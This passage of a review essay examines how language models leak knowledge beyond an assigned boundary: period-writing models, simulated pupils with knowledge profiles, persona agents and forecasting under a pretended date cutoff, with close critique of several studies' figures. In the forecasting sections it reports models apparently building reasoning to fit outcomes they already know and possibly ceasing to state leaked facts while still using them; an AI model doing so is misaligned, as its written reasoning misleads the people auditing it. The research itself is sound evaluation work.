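Astra was trained on text about the Second World War, antibiotics and the internet, yet its prose matches the requested date better than Talkie's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (94.5 to 100 for Astra and 82.4 to 92.4 for Talkie).

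A model trained only on old text does not automatically learn how the 1840s differ from the 1920s. Talkie's training text probably contains more from the later decades, which would explain why its answers tend to sound too modern for their target dates. Writing for a particular decade is a skill, and knowledge of later periods may help with it. A date classifier can therefore rank a model that has this knowledge above one that mostly lacks it, so a high score is not evidence that a model lacks later knowledge.

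Talkie and Astra differ in much more than what they know, so comparing them can't show how later knowledge affects style. Comparing GPT-4.1 before and after fine-tuning is cleaner. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned it on 340 examples, and its date fidelity rose from 65.8 to 98.9. Its knowledge score, which includes questions it should decline, fell from 68.9 to 62.7, but that drop is within the margin of error. The model learned to sound right for the period but didn't get noticeably better at keeping to what people knew then.

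Gemini 3.7 Flash has the best knowledge score in the table, but its prose matched the period less well than Talkie's. Its score is high enough that it must have declined to answer nearly all 62 unanswerable questions.

Talkie does better on a test that involves no writing. With an open model, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to a genuine period answer and to several wrong ones. On the questions with missing text, Talkie's base model gave the genuine answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. A model with the same design, trained on the modern web, did so 18.2% of the time. This test comes closer to measuring what a model has absorbed than what it can imitate, but it is hard to apply meaningfully to closed models or to models that reason before answering.

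### Anachronisms of style, fact and attitude

Some kinds of anachronism are better evidence of leakage than others. An 1888 medical textbook calls the contraction of the heart the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls it the "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but Underwood and colleagues note that the phrase was rare before 1960. This anachronism of style shows that the model learned to write from later text, but it doesn't reveal anything that a doctor in 1888 could not have known.

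A factual anachronism is the better evidence, because someone can look up the date. A persona in 1913 that puts Alsace in France, or blames beri-beri on a missing vitamin, is drawing on later events or later science. It can still be hard to say when a scientific idea became available, because the correct theory often has a few supporters before most scientists accept it.

Anachronisms of attitude are the hardest to judge. One of the 250 passages in the earlier paper describes sunrise on the moon as imagined in 1913. The writer pictured rich colours because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. A model that described a harsh white light under a black sky would reveal later knowledge without mentioning any later event, which is unstated leakage.

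Other differences in attitude have less to do with knowledge. Writers in 1913 often made racial generalisations about places outside Europe. A model may leave these out because its developers trained it to avoid offensive text. The readers in the earlier paper had trouble deciding how ethnocentric an answer needed to be.

The newest models also tend to exaggerate how old-fashioned people were. In Chronologic, characters in the models' nineteenth-century dialogue used "thee" and "thou" where no one at the time would have, and some of the women were exaggeratedly pious. A novelist of the 1880s could not have known which of her manners would look quaint in 2026, so this exaggeration may come from hindsight, even when every fact is right.

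A model may still be using later knowledge when its text has none of the three faults, so some researchers search its written reasoning for later facts or probe its internal activations while it plays Darwin.

### What happens when the context is wrong

Underwood and colleagues also ran Chronologic on GPT-5.4 with the descriptions of the writers shuffled between questions, so a question about fashion might come with a description of an engineering textbook. The score for missing text fell from 89.9 to 83.7, the knowledge score from 93.1 to 85.9, and the score for writing in context from 68.0 to 54.3.

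The losses of about 6 to 14 points show that GPT-5.4 uses the description it receives. If it had given every question the same generic Victorian answer, shuffling would have made no difference. The largest loss came where the description matters most, since an Indian nationalist's view of Macaulay is a poor guide to a British official's.

But the run provides very little evidence about leakage, because a model can follow a description closely and still use later knowledge. The shuffled descriptions all came from the same century, so they mostly replaced one period viewpoint with another. The ferrite rod question has the same correct answer with any of them, because the antenna appeared after 1930. A test for leakage would need dates from both before and after the antenna appeared. A researcher could ask about it once as of 1924 and once as of 1950, and check whether the model declines the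 first time and answers the second.

### Models trained only on old text

A model that has never read about an event could provide a baseline for how well a model can guess about it. Underwood and colleagues wrote that only training from scratch on period text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism. That guarantee holds only if the training data contains no later text, which is hard to ensure.

Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's training text with a classifier that looks for anachronistic word sequences. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. Modern systems for transcribing scanned pages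 also sometimes insert modern facts.

Training Talkie to hold conversations introduced more modern influence. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data and began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar period sources. They then used one Claude model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version answered in listicles. The version of Talkie that scored 87.7 on date fidelity was therefore shaped partly by modern models, although the base model, which did not receive this training, scored much lower.

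Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, and removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. In the conversational training, the model's answers could use only words from a period source passage and a short list of function words.

Some later text got through the filter. The library catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to such volumes, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

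One test measured leakage with 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025, asking each model whether it knew the event and when it happened. The strict score requires the right year and correct details that were not in the question. The relaxed score requires only the details.

| Model | Training text ends | Earlier events, strict / relaxed (%) | Later events, strict / relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
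| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned on 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts, shows why the scores for earlier events matter. It leaked nothing, but under the strict rule it also recalled no events from its own period, so the absence of leaks is very weak evidence that it lacks later knowledge. Talkie's result is stronger evidence, since it has a fair amount of knowledge about the years before 1931 and gave correct details of only about nine of the 1,025 later events. Even so, its strict score of 0.0% doesn't prove that it has no later knowledge, because its makers had already found that it had some about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could have got in too, and that these would be harder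 to detect than events.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) checked a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 for modern text before training models on it. The catalogue dates did not flag any of the 13 modern scans that he found by another route. Searching for modern words and dates caught many modern texts but also flagged genuine older ones. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan taken out in 1908 ran until 1968, and a humorous story of 1905 was set in 1953. Scanning errors had also turned 1289 into 1989.

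After removing what post-1918 text he could, Kocur estimated that such text still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection, counting only what came from the collection's library of transcribed literature. The certain cases include 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The library had filed them by the period of the original work, and a search for modern vocabulary would probably miss them.

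### Language models as judges of anachronism

Since people find this work slow and difficult, researchers increasingly give it to language models. Chronologic offers some evidence that this can work. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below half marks and asked the models that wrote them to choose between each one and a genuine period answer. Reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the fictional characters in CHARM, the models could often recognise a fault they had failed to avoid. But they may have been recognising machine-written prose rather than anachronisms, and the test doesn't separate the two.

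Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested the narrower skill of deciding whether something was possible at a given date. They gave GPT-4.1 lists of statements about US presidents, such as one appearing in a photograph while in office, and asked it to mark each as possible or not. In lists of 6 and 20 statements, it was right at least 98% of the time. (The published results for lists of 10 match those of another experiment digit for digit, so they are probably a copying error.)

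GPT-4.1 wrongly ruled out photographs of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore in office, although photography was already practical, and wrongly accepted that Barack Obama and George W. Bush could have used generative AI as president. The answer key also has problems. It marks GPT-4.1 wrong for saying that Ulysses Grant could not have used the White House telephone, but the paper dates that telephone to 1879, two years after he left office.

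GPT-4.1 did much worse when it had to compare several lifetimes. When asked whether the four presidents in a group had all been alive at the same time, it was right 93% to 96% of the time in lists where no group's lifetimes all overlapped, but only 62% to 66% of the time in lists where every group's did. A judge with that bias would report anachronisms that are not there. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort put presidents in order without a mistake, but Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran the anachronism test only on GPT-4.1.

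The test also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Each statement named one person and one activity, whereas a judge reading a page of imitation Victorian prose has to find the datable claims first. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected only about 1.8% of the statements in lists of 20 where every statement was possible. But if its errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false alarm on about 30% of pages without anachronisms that each contained 20 datable claims.

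## Simulated pupils who know more than their profile allows

A written *knowledge profile* sets the limits of what a simulated pupil should know. It describes what the pupil has mastered, what they get wrong and how far their reasoning goes. The profile is needed because no reference book records what a particular nine-year-old understands about subtraction, whereas a historian can look up when radio engineers began using ferrite rods.

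Xu and colleagues examined conversations between human teachers and three simulated pupils with such profiles. A reply that shows knowledge or reasoning beyond the profile is a case of *competence leakage*.

### A boy who never borrows

One of the pupils is Raphael, a third-grader who has just worked out 325 − 74 and got 351. The correct answer is 251, but to find it he would have to borrow from the hundreds column. Raphael doesn't know about borrowing, so in each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger one. For a problem with the digits abc − def, the digits of his answer are

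|a − d|, |b − e|, |c − f|

The pupil also knows his subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, so he gets 18 − 9 right, although his column method would give 11. He can name the ones, tens and hundreds places and can explain carrying in addition. He doesn't know that he could check a subtraction by adding.

If a teacher shows the simulated pupil how to borrow, he follows the directions, then goes back to his own method on the next problem. The exercise is meant to train teachers to draw out a child's thinking, so the profile doesn't allow him to learn.

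Raphael's mistake is a fixed procedure, so the profile predicts his exact wrong answers. When a teacher asks how many apples are left if she takes 30 from 325, he should say 315. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated Raphael gives the correct answer, 295, which violates the profile.

The other two pupils have different limits. Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and doesn't know that 2 + 6 equals 6 + 2. Caleb, in fifth grade, identifies a mystery powder by testing five properties and doesn't realize that fewer tests might be enough.

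### How often the pupils leaked

Human annotators marked 488 of the 3,339 pupil utterances in the 130 transcripts as violating the profile. Xu and colleagues then sorted the violations by type. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses a fact or method it should lack, as with the 295 apples. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices its own mistake or learns when it shouldn't. In one transcript, Raphael was offered a hint and replied that he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time.

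| Pupil and model | Utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage (% of violations) | Metacognition leakage (% of violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecilia, GPT-4o | 958 | 181 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Raphael, GPT-5.3-chat | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Caleb, GPT-5.3-chat | 613 | 56 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

The two kinds of leakage together account for at most 65% of all violations, or about 9.5% of all utterances. The true figures may be lower because one utterance can have both labels. The study included only transcripts with at least one violation, so the 9.5% is not an estimate of how often simulated pupils leak in general.

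Most of the remaining violations are either under-competence or breaches that fit no other category. Raphael should confidently answer 150 when asked for 120 − 70, so "I don't know" is under-competence. At least 56% of Cecilia's violations involved no leakage. Her profile includes rules about wording, such as never saying that she can only count to 20, and breaches of these rules may account for some of those violations.

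The paper doesn't report how well the human annotators agreed with one another, and refers to an earlier study for that figure. Four language models sorted the violations into types. At least three of them agreed on 78% of the violations, and people sorted the rest. A human checked 30 of the agreed cases and confirmed the majority label in 93%. But the models had seen the annotators' notes on each violation, so their agreement partly reflects those notes. They were also given only utterances that annotators had already marked, so this step doesn't measure how many leaks the annotators missed.

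### Replaying the leaks

A leak in a long conversation could come from the teacher's last question or from the conversation before it. To find out which, Xu and colleagues took cases in which Raphael or Caleb had leaked and asked a model the teacher's question again, with the same profile, under four conditions. The table gives the share of new replies that violated the profile when the pupil was played by GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks.

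| What came before the teacher's question | Raphael (%) | Caleb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a model reworded the question if it made no sense alone) | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The original conversation, pasted into the model's instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| The original conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A new conversation, with the same teacher's questions but the model's own replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

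When asked a single question, Caleb stayed within his profile nearly four times out of five, even though every question came from a lesson in which he had used knowledge outside it. A developer who tested him only with isolated questions would greatly overestimate how well he keeps to his profile. Single questions also produced the fewest violations in four of the five model configurations tested.

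Rerunning the lesson is also only a partial solution. In the new conversations, which come closest to real use, Caleb violated his profile only a third of the time, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

The evidence that conversation itself causes the leaks is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages are consistent with 20 Raphael cases and 17 Caleb cases, each run three times, so the samples are probably small. If so, the difference between 61.7% and 70.0% is five replies out of 60. The larger increases came from replaying the original conversation, which may already have contained leaks that the model tried to stay consistent with.

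The paper calls these percentages "recurrence", which is also slightly misleading because any violation counted, even one different from the original. The language models that judged the replies were given the original reply and a human's reason for faulting it, which could have made them quicker to find fault again. The experiment also didn't replay moments when the pupils had behaved correctly, so it can't show how often a longer conversation creates new violations.

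The other configurations were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to none or high. More capable models generally violated the profiles less often, but GPT-5.3-chat was at a disadvantage because all the cases were ones it had failed. Comparing the two GPT-5.5 configurations is fairer. High reasoning effort slightly reduced violations on single questions but increased them in all three conditions with a conversation. Working out the right answer first may make it harder for a model to leave that answer out, though the experiment didn't test this.

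### Why one correct answer proves little

A correct answer from a simulated pupil does not by itself show that the model used knowledge outside the pupil's profile, because the pupil might have reached it in several ways that are open to a real child. The evidence is stronger when a first-year Harry Potter names his future wife, since that answer almost certainly draws on later knowledge.

A correct answer doesn't always show that the model used a skill the pupil lacks. Raphael's method correctly gives 311 for 325 − 14 because no column requires borrowing. Even the answer of 295 apples is not conclusive, since a child who can't borrow might count back from 325 in tens: 315, 305, 295. A pupil may also guess right on a multiple-choice question. And a real Raphael might learn to borrow during the lesson, which is normally the lesson's purpose.

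A convincing test therefore needs a series of problems. The misconception should lead to a particular wrong answer on some problems, and should not affect the answer on others, which serve as the permitted-use control. The pupil's explanations are also evidence. A pupil who repeatedly gets the borrowing problems right and describes exchanging a hundred for ten tens has gone beyond Raphael's profile, regardless of how the first correct answer came about.

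Whether learning counts as leakage depends on what the developer intended. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, want developers to settle this in advance. They describe a "competence paradox", in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone with partial knowledge. Since the model can't forget what it knows, they propose giving every simulated pupil an *epistemic state specification*, which defines what the pupil can draw on at a given moment, what causes its systematic mistakes, and whether and how its knowledge changes. A label from E0 to E4 summarises the specification.

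| Level | What the specification contains |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing about what the pupil knows or why it makes mistakes |
| E1 | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or error patterns, with no learning |
| E2 | Knowledge or errors that change with an outside marker, such as position in the curriculum |
| E3 | A stable set of misconceptions or partial procedures that produces the errors |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to records of real pupils |

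No single level of the scale fully describes Raphael, because each level combines the source of a pupil's errors with the way the pupil changes. His mistakes come from a stable misconception, as in E3, but he never learns, as in E1.

Yuan and colleagues did not test their proposal, and they acknowledge that its benefits are unproven. The results for Raphael suggest that a specification won't prevent leakage by itself, since the model broke his even though it was detailed. A specification is useful because it makes a leak identifiable. If the developer has written down that Raphael subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, a tester can change the numbers and wording and see whether he still does.

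### Comparing simulated pupils with real ones

Records of real pupils provide a limit on what a simulated pupil should know that doesn't depend on a developer's idea of a child. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on maths problems. At each turn, they had a model write the pupil's next message from the conversation so far, then compared it with the pupil's actual message.

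The prompted models gave too many correct answers. This had little effect on their scores for matching whether the real pupil was right, because most of the pupils' answers were right too. GPT-4.1, with a simple instruction to act like a student, matched on 59% of turns, slightly more than the models Scarlatos and colleagues had fine-tuned on real chats. But when the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 2.2% of the time. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering, did so 0.9% of the time, and the fine-tuned models between 5% and 8%.

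A low score here doesn't necessarily mean leakage, since even an experienced teacher can't always predict which mistake a child will make next. There is better evidence in a version where GPT-4.1 also received a summary of the same conversation, including the pupil's errors, and still reproduced the error only 18.7% of the time. The model may sometimes have made the pupil's mistake at a different point in the conversation, but it no longer lacked information about the pupil's errors.

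In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. This replaces describing a pupil in a prompt. They first trained a small model on pooled records from many learners, then trained it further on one person's records. The first score measures how well the simulator's answers match that person's own.

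| Domain and measure | GPT-5.4, prompted | Trained simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: same move as the player (%) | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| English: match to the learner's error profile (0 to 100) | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Maths: same option as the student (%) | 61.2 | 63.8 |

These scores don't measure leakage rates. In maths, matching a student's correct answer counts as much as matching a mistake, so a model that was always right would do well at imitating a strong student. In chess, GPT-5.4 may fail to match a player's move because it plays too well or because it plays badly.

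The second score is how often the simulator moves to the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. In maths, the trained simulators did so 91.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.0%. Yang and colleagues treat a higher score as better, because a pupil who never responds to guidance is no use for training a tutor. For Raphael, however, moving to the correct answer after guidance would be a violation.

The score has a weakness even for a pupil who is supposed to learn, because it compares the simulator's new answer with the correct one rather than with what a real student did next. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, so no real student had responded to it. A simulator that accepted every correction at once would score 100%. Yuan and colleagues warn against training teachers on this kind of pupil.

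The trained simulators did prove useful for training a chess tutor. Competitive players found 90.5% of the tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. However, the first tutor's training also included a separate penalty for misdescribing the board, so the more faithful simulated student may account for little of the improvement.

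### Agents that are too capable for their persona

The same problem can arise when a model acts for a persona, for example by ordering food or writing code. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *capability intrusion* for an agent's inability to hold back an ability its persona should lack, and gives the example of a primary-school pupil who solves formal algebra.

The benchmark has 2,460 tasks. In each one, the model's instructions describe a person in great detail, and the task depends on one or more of that person's traits without naming them. For example, a vegan persona might have to order a meal, and a program checks the order for animal products. The main measure is the full-pass rate, the share of tasks in which the model passes every check. Among 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 84.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.9%. GPT-6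 Astra reached 82.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest rate, at 50.5%.

None of these figures measures capability intrusion, which has no score of its own. More than half of the tasks concern the persona's interests, and an agent can fail these without using knowledge the persona lacks, for example by ordering beef while playing a vegan. One coding task comes closer. The persona is a developer who writes no comments and very little error handling, and the program has to read a file with faulty lines, which a careful programmer would write code to handle. An agent that adds this code is following its own good habits instead of the persona's. But the developer may know how to handle errors and not bother, so the task still tests whether the agent imitates the persona's habits more than whether it imitates ignorance.

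The benchmark's results support the case against relying on a single format. Its tasks use questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop applications, and in the chats another speaker pushes the persona to act out of character. Grok 4.6 passed 81.7% of the questionnaire tasks but only 52.9% of the chat tasks. To compare formats fairly, Huang and colleagues also ran six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that were available in all four formats. Astra passed 85.0% of the scenarios as questionnaires and 85.7% as chats, but only 64.3% in every format. Some of that drop is expected because the agent has to pass four times. If Astra's results in the four formats were independent, it would pass all four in about 52% of scenarios.

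## Forecasting questions answered under a pretended cutoff

A date is the easiest knowledge boundary to write into a prompt. The persona here is just a forecaster, with no name, schooling or way of speaking, who knows nothing about events after 1 January 2023.

Li and colleagues call forecasting under a pretended cutoff *simulated ignorance*, because the outcome is probably in the model's training data and the model must answer as if it weren't. In *true ignorance*, the event happened after the training data ended.

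### Nine models sent back to January 2023

The questions came from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and all had yes-or-no answers. One was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Li and colleagues list training cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2025 for their nine models. They split the questions into about 200 that resolved before April 2024 and about 275 that resolved after January 2025. Every model had probably seen the answers to the earlier group, and none should have seen the answers to the later one.

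Each model answered under four prompts, with and without the pretended cutoff, and with and without a request for written reasoning before the forecast. The prompts without the cutoff show how well a model does when it may use everything it knows. If a model's scores on these prompts were no better for the earlier questions than for the later ones, there would be little sign of knowledge to suppress.

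Let E₀ be the average Brier score on the earlier questions without the cutoff instruction, E₁ the score on the same questions with it, and L₁ the score on the later questions with it. Then

remaining gap = L₁ − E₁

share removed = (E₁ − E₀) / (L₁ − E₀)

Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive gap means the model forecasts better on the questions whose answers it is supposed to have forgotten. If the instruction works, the scores on the earlier questions get worse until they match those on the later ones.

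The instruction removed 48% of the gap, and all nine models still did better on the earlier questions. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) report a similar failure with economic data, which models could still recall when told to respect a historical boundary. (The next section describes regression tests for that kind of recall.)

The instruction removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. These figures imply original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17, so the two subjects differed less before the instruction than after it. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder to suppress. That is plausible, but the 200 or so earlier questions were spread over six subjects, so each subject's result rests on only a few dozen.

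When answering directly, the models that Li and colleagues classed as reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.086 against 0.064. Asking for written reasoning raised the gaps slightly, to 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, teaches it to build a plausible argument for an answer it already has.

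The experiment can't test that explanation. The comparison is also rough, because it compares three models with six, and the six include two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released as reasoning models.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean better pretending. A model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 on both groups and show no gap, but its forecasts would be useless. To rule this out, a researcher would need to check that the model can still use what it learned before 2023 when given the instruction.

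### Reasoning that passes inspection

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o read the written reasoning on the earlier questions and look for facts from after the pretended cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the texts from reasoning models and 98.2% of the texts from other models. The forecasts were still more accurate than they should have been, so the few leaks stated in the reasoning seem unlikely to explain all of the extra accuracy.

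The audit may have missed some leaks. Human readers checked 36 texts and agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them, but that sample is too small to show how often GPT-4o passes a text that contains a leak. GPT-4o's training data end in late 2023, so it might not flag an undated fact from early 2024.

Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that Turkey and Hungary had both ratified, which did not happen until March 2023. On the Ukraine ceasefire question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and settled on 4%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model built this reasoning to fit the actual outcome. But a forecaster in January 2023 could also have arrived at 4%, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak.

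A model doesn't need to recall an outcome clearly for its score to improve a lot. In Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, the leaked forecast is a blend of the honest forecast H and the outcome Y (1 or 0):

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Leaked knowledge moves the forecast a fraction w, the weight, of the way to the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Moving halfway cuts the score by 75%, as in the first section's invented forecast, which rose from 60% to 80%.

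The same formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the leakage in Li and colleagues' experiment must be. The remaining gap averages about 0.07 across the nine models. The models scored about 0.24 on the later questions, so with the instruction they must have scored about 0.17 on the earlier ones. If the two groups were equally hard and every forecast moved by the same proportion, a w of only 0.16 would produce that difference. For an event that happened, it would raise a forecast from 40% without leakage to just under 50%, which nobody reading the reasoning would find suspicious.

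In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) audited reasoning in more detail by splitting each text into separate claims, searching for the date each claim became public, and estimating how much it affected the forecast. They estimated this effect with Shapley values, which average how much the forecast changes when a claim is added to different combinations of the other claims. Their leakage score is the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the cutoff.

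The table shows the results for prompts that stated a cutoff and gave the model no search tool. In the self-review version, the model also checked its answer for facts from after the cutoff. Accuracy is 100 minus the Brier score, with the Brier score expressed as a percentage.

| Model | Leaked influence, outcomes in training data (%) | Leaked influence, outcomes after training (%) | Leaked influence after self-review, outcomes in training data (%) | Accuracy before and after self-review |
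|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 80.5 / 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 86.8 / 86.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 83.9 / 84.0 |

The second column acts as a false-alarm rate, since no model could have remembered those outcomes. In the first column, the audit clearly detects more than false alarms. But self-review removed over two-thirds of Qwen's visible leakage and lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Either the leaked claims mattered less than the audit estimated, or the model stopped stating them but kept using them.

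Other tasks produced far more visible leakage. In one, Qwen was told to use only knowledge from before December 2019 to rank groups of five American stocks by their returns over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Claims from after the cutoff accounted for 26.0% of the influence on its rankings. For a task on basketball players' salaries, the figure was 58.5%. Finding little leakage in yes-or-no forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the same prompt will prevent it in other tasks.

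Self-review also affected the share rankings. Qwen's score fell from 0.704 to 0.602, where 0.5 is the average for random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The leaked claims had probably been improving these rankings.

### Whether the later questions are harder

The two groups contain different questions, so Li and colleagues compared how human forecasters did on each. They used only forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. The human scores were nearly equal, but the model figures printed beside them seem to come from the wrong prompt.

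| Forecasts | Earlier questions | Later questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 | 0.011 |
| Models, as printed | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Models with the pretended cutoff, worked out from the published gaps | about 0.17 | 0.24 | about 0.07 |

The paper labels the 0.11 as simulated ignorance. That can't be right if the remaining gaps are 0.086 and 0.064. It does match the score for models without the instruction, both in the paper's opening diagram and when worked out from the 48%. With the corrected figure, the models' difference is about six times the human one, down from about twelve. (The diagram has its own problem. It gives scores of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.26, which would mean that the instruction removed only 13% of the gap, though it may describe a single model.)

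The human scores suggest that the earlier and later questions were about equally hard for people who could read the news when each one opened. But the persona's knowledge was supposed to end in January 2023, at most about 15 months before the earlier questions and at least two years before the later ones. Someone who had stopped reading the news then would probably do worse on the later questions, so even a model that obeyed the cutoff perfectly might score lower on them.

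The comparison can also hide leakage, because a model that is truly ignorant of an outcome may still know other things from after its pretended cutoff. When asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from 25 November 2024, nearly two years after its pretended cutoff. Li and colleagues present this answer as an example of true ignorance, but by the definition used here it is stated leakage. The gap misses this leakage because it measures only how much better the model does on the earlier questions.

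The ceasefire question also appears to be in the wrong group. It resolved no later than 1 January 2025, and the paper gives Gemini's cutoff as January 2025. Misplaced questions like this would make the gap look too small, because a model that had seen their outcomes would score better on the later group.

GPT-5.1's quarterly score worsened by about 0.13 at its training-data cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the later questions were simply harder, all the models should have gotten worse at about the same time.

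The other check compares the same two models on the same questions, which are from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek's training data covered that period, but GPT-5.1's did not.

| Model | Last quarter of 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek did better than GPT-5.1 on the 2024 questions and slightly worse on the later ones, so general ability can't explain its advantage on the 2024 questions. DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.094 between the two periods and GPT-5.1's by 0.006, a difference of 0.088. Comparing the two models gives better evidence than the human comparison, because both models faced the same questions.

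The result is still based on only two models, and the paper reports neither the number of questions nor a margin of error for it. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, which matters because the questions run to the end of December. The total number of questions is 470 in one passage and 477 elsewhere. The two main groups add up to 477, which leaves no questions for the last quarter of 2024, although that quarter should fall between them. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain until someone reconciles these details.

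### A gap that appears without memorised answers

Zhang and Stadie found that models can show a similar gap on outcomes they have never seen. They scored five leading models, each only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff. They then split the questions in half by date and compared each model's forecasts with the crowd's. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061.

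They attribute this to recency. A model has more information about the months just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even if it has memorised no outcomes. The effect is nearly as large as the 0.07 gap that remained in Li and colleagues' experiment. The models, questions and scoring differ, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong, but a gap of that size can arise without recalled outcomes.

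Collecting more questions would not solve the problem. Zhang and Stadie write the observed Brier score as

observed score = honest score − leakage

The data give only the left-hand side, the observed score. An observed score of 0.17 could involve no leakage, or it could be an honest score of 0.24 that leakage lowered by 0.07. Without other information, any leakage from 0 to 0.83 would fit, since a Brier score can't exceed 1.

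A pretended cutoff changes which recent knowledge a model may use. A model forecasting an event in early 2025 may properly use what it learned about 2024, but a persona living in January 2023 may not. Any advantage the persona gains from that knowledge is leakage, even if the model never saw the outcome. Li and colleagues' gap could therefore reflect recalled outcomes, later background knowledge and the greater difficulty of forecasting further ahead. Only the first two would mean that the instruction failed.

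Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to isolate recalled outcomes. One is to look for a sudden jump in the score at the training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. The other is to subtract the change in a comparison model that wasn't trained on the outcomes but loses accuracy over time in the same way.

To test these methods, the researchers further trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's omitted them. At the date where the planted outcomes stopped, the first copy's score jumped by 0.052 and the second's by 0.012. The documents containing outcomes improved scores by about 0.01 with one per question and by 0.063 with 64.

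The methods found much less in models already in use. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other companies. One of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a jump of 0.078 in a separate comparison with archived forecasts from earlier GPT-5 models. The main comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so it could have missed leakage as large as the gap in Li and colleagues' experiment.

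By this standard, Li and colleagues were right to check each model's own cutoff. But they used quarterly averages and gave no margins of error, so a jump is hard to distinguish from a steep decline or one unlucky quarter. DeepSeek's reported jump of 0.17 is well above the 0.094 difference between its two averages, which suggests the quarter after its cutoff was unusually bad.

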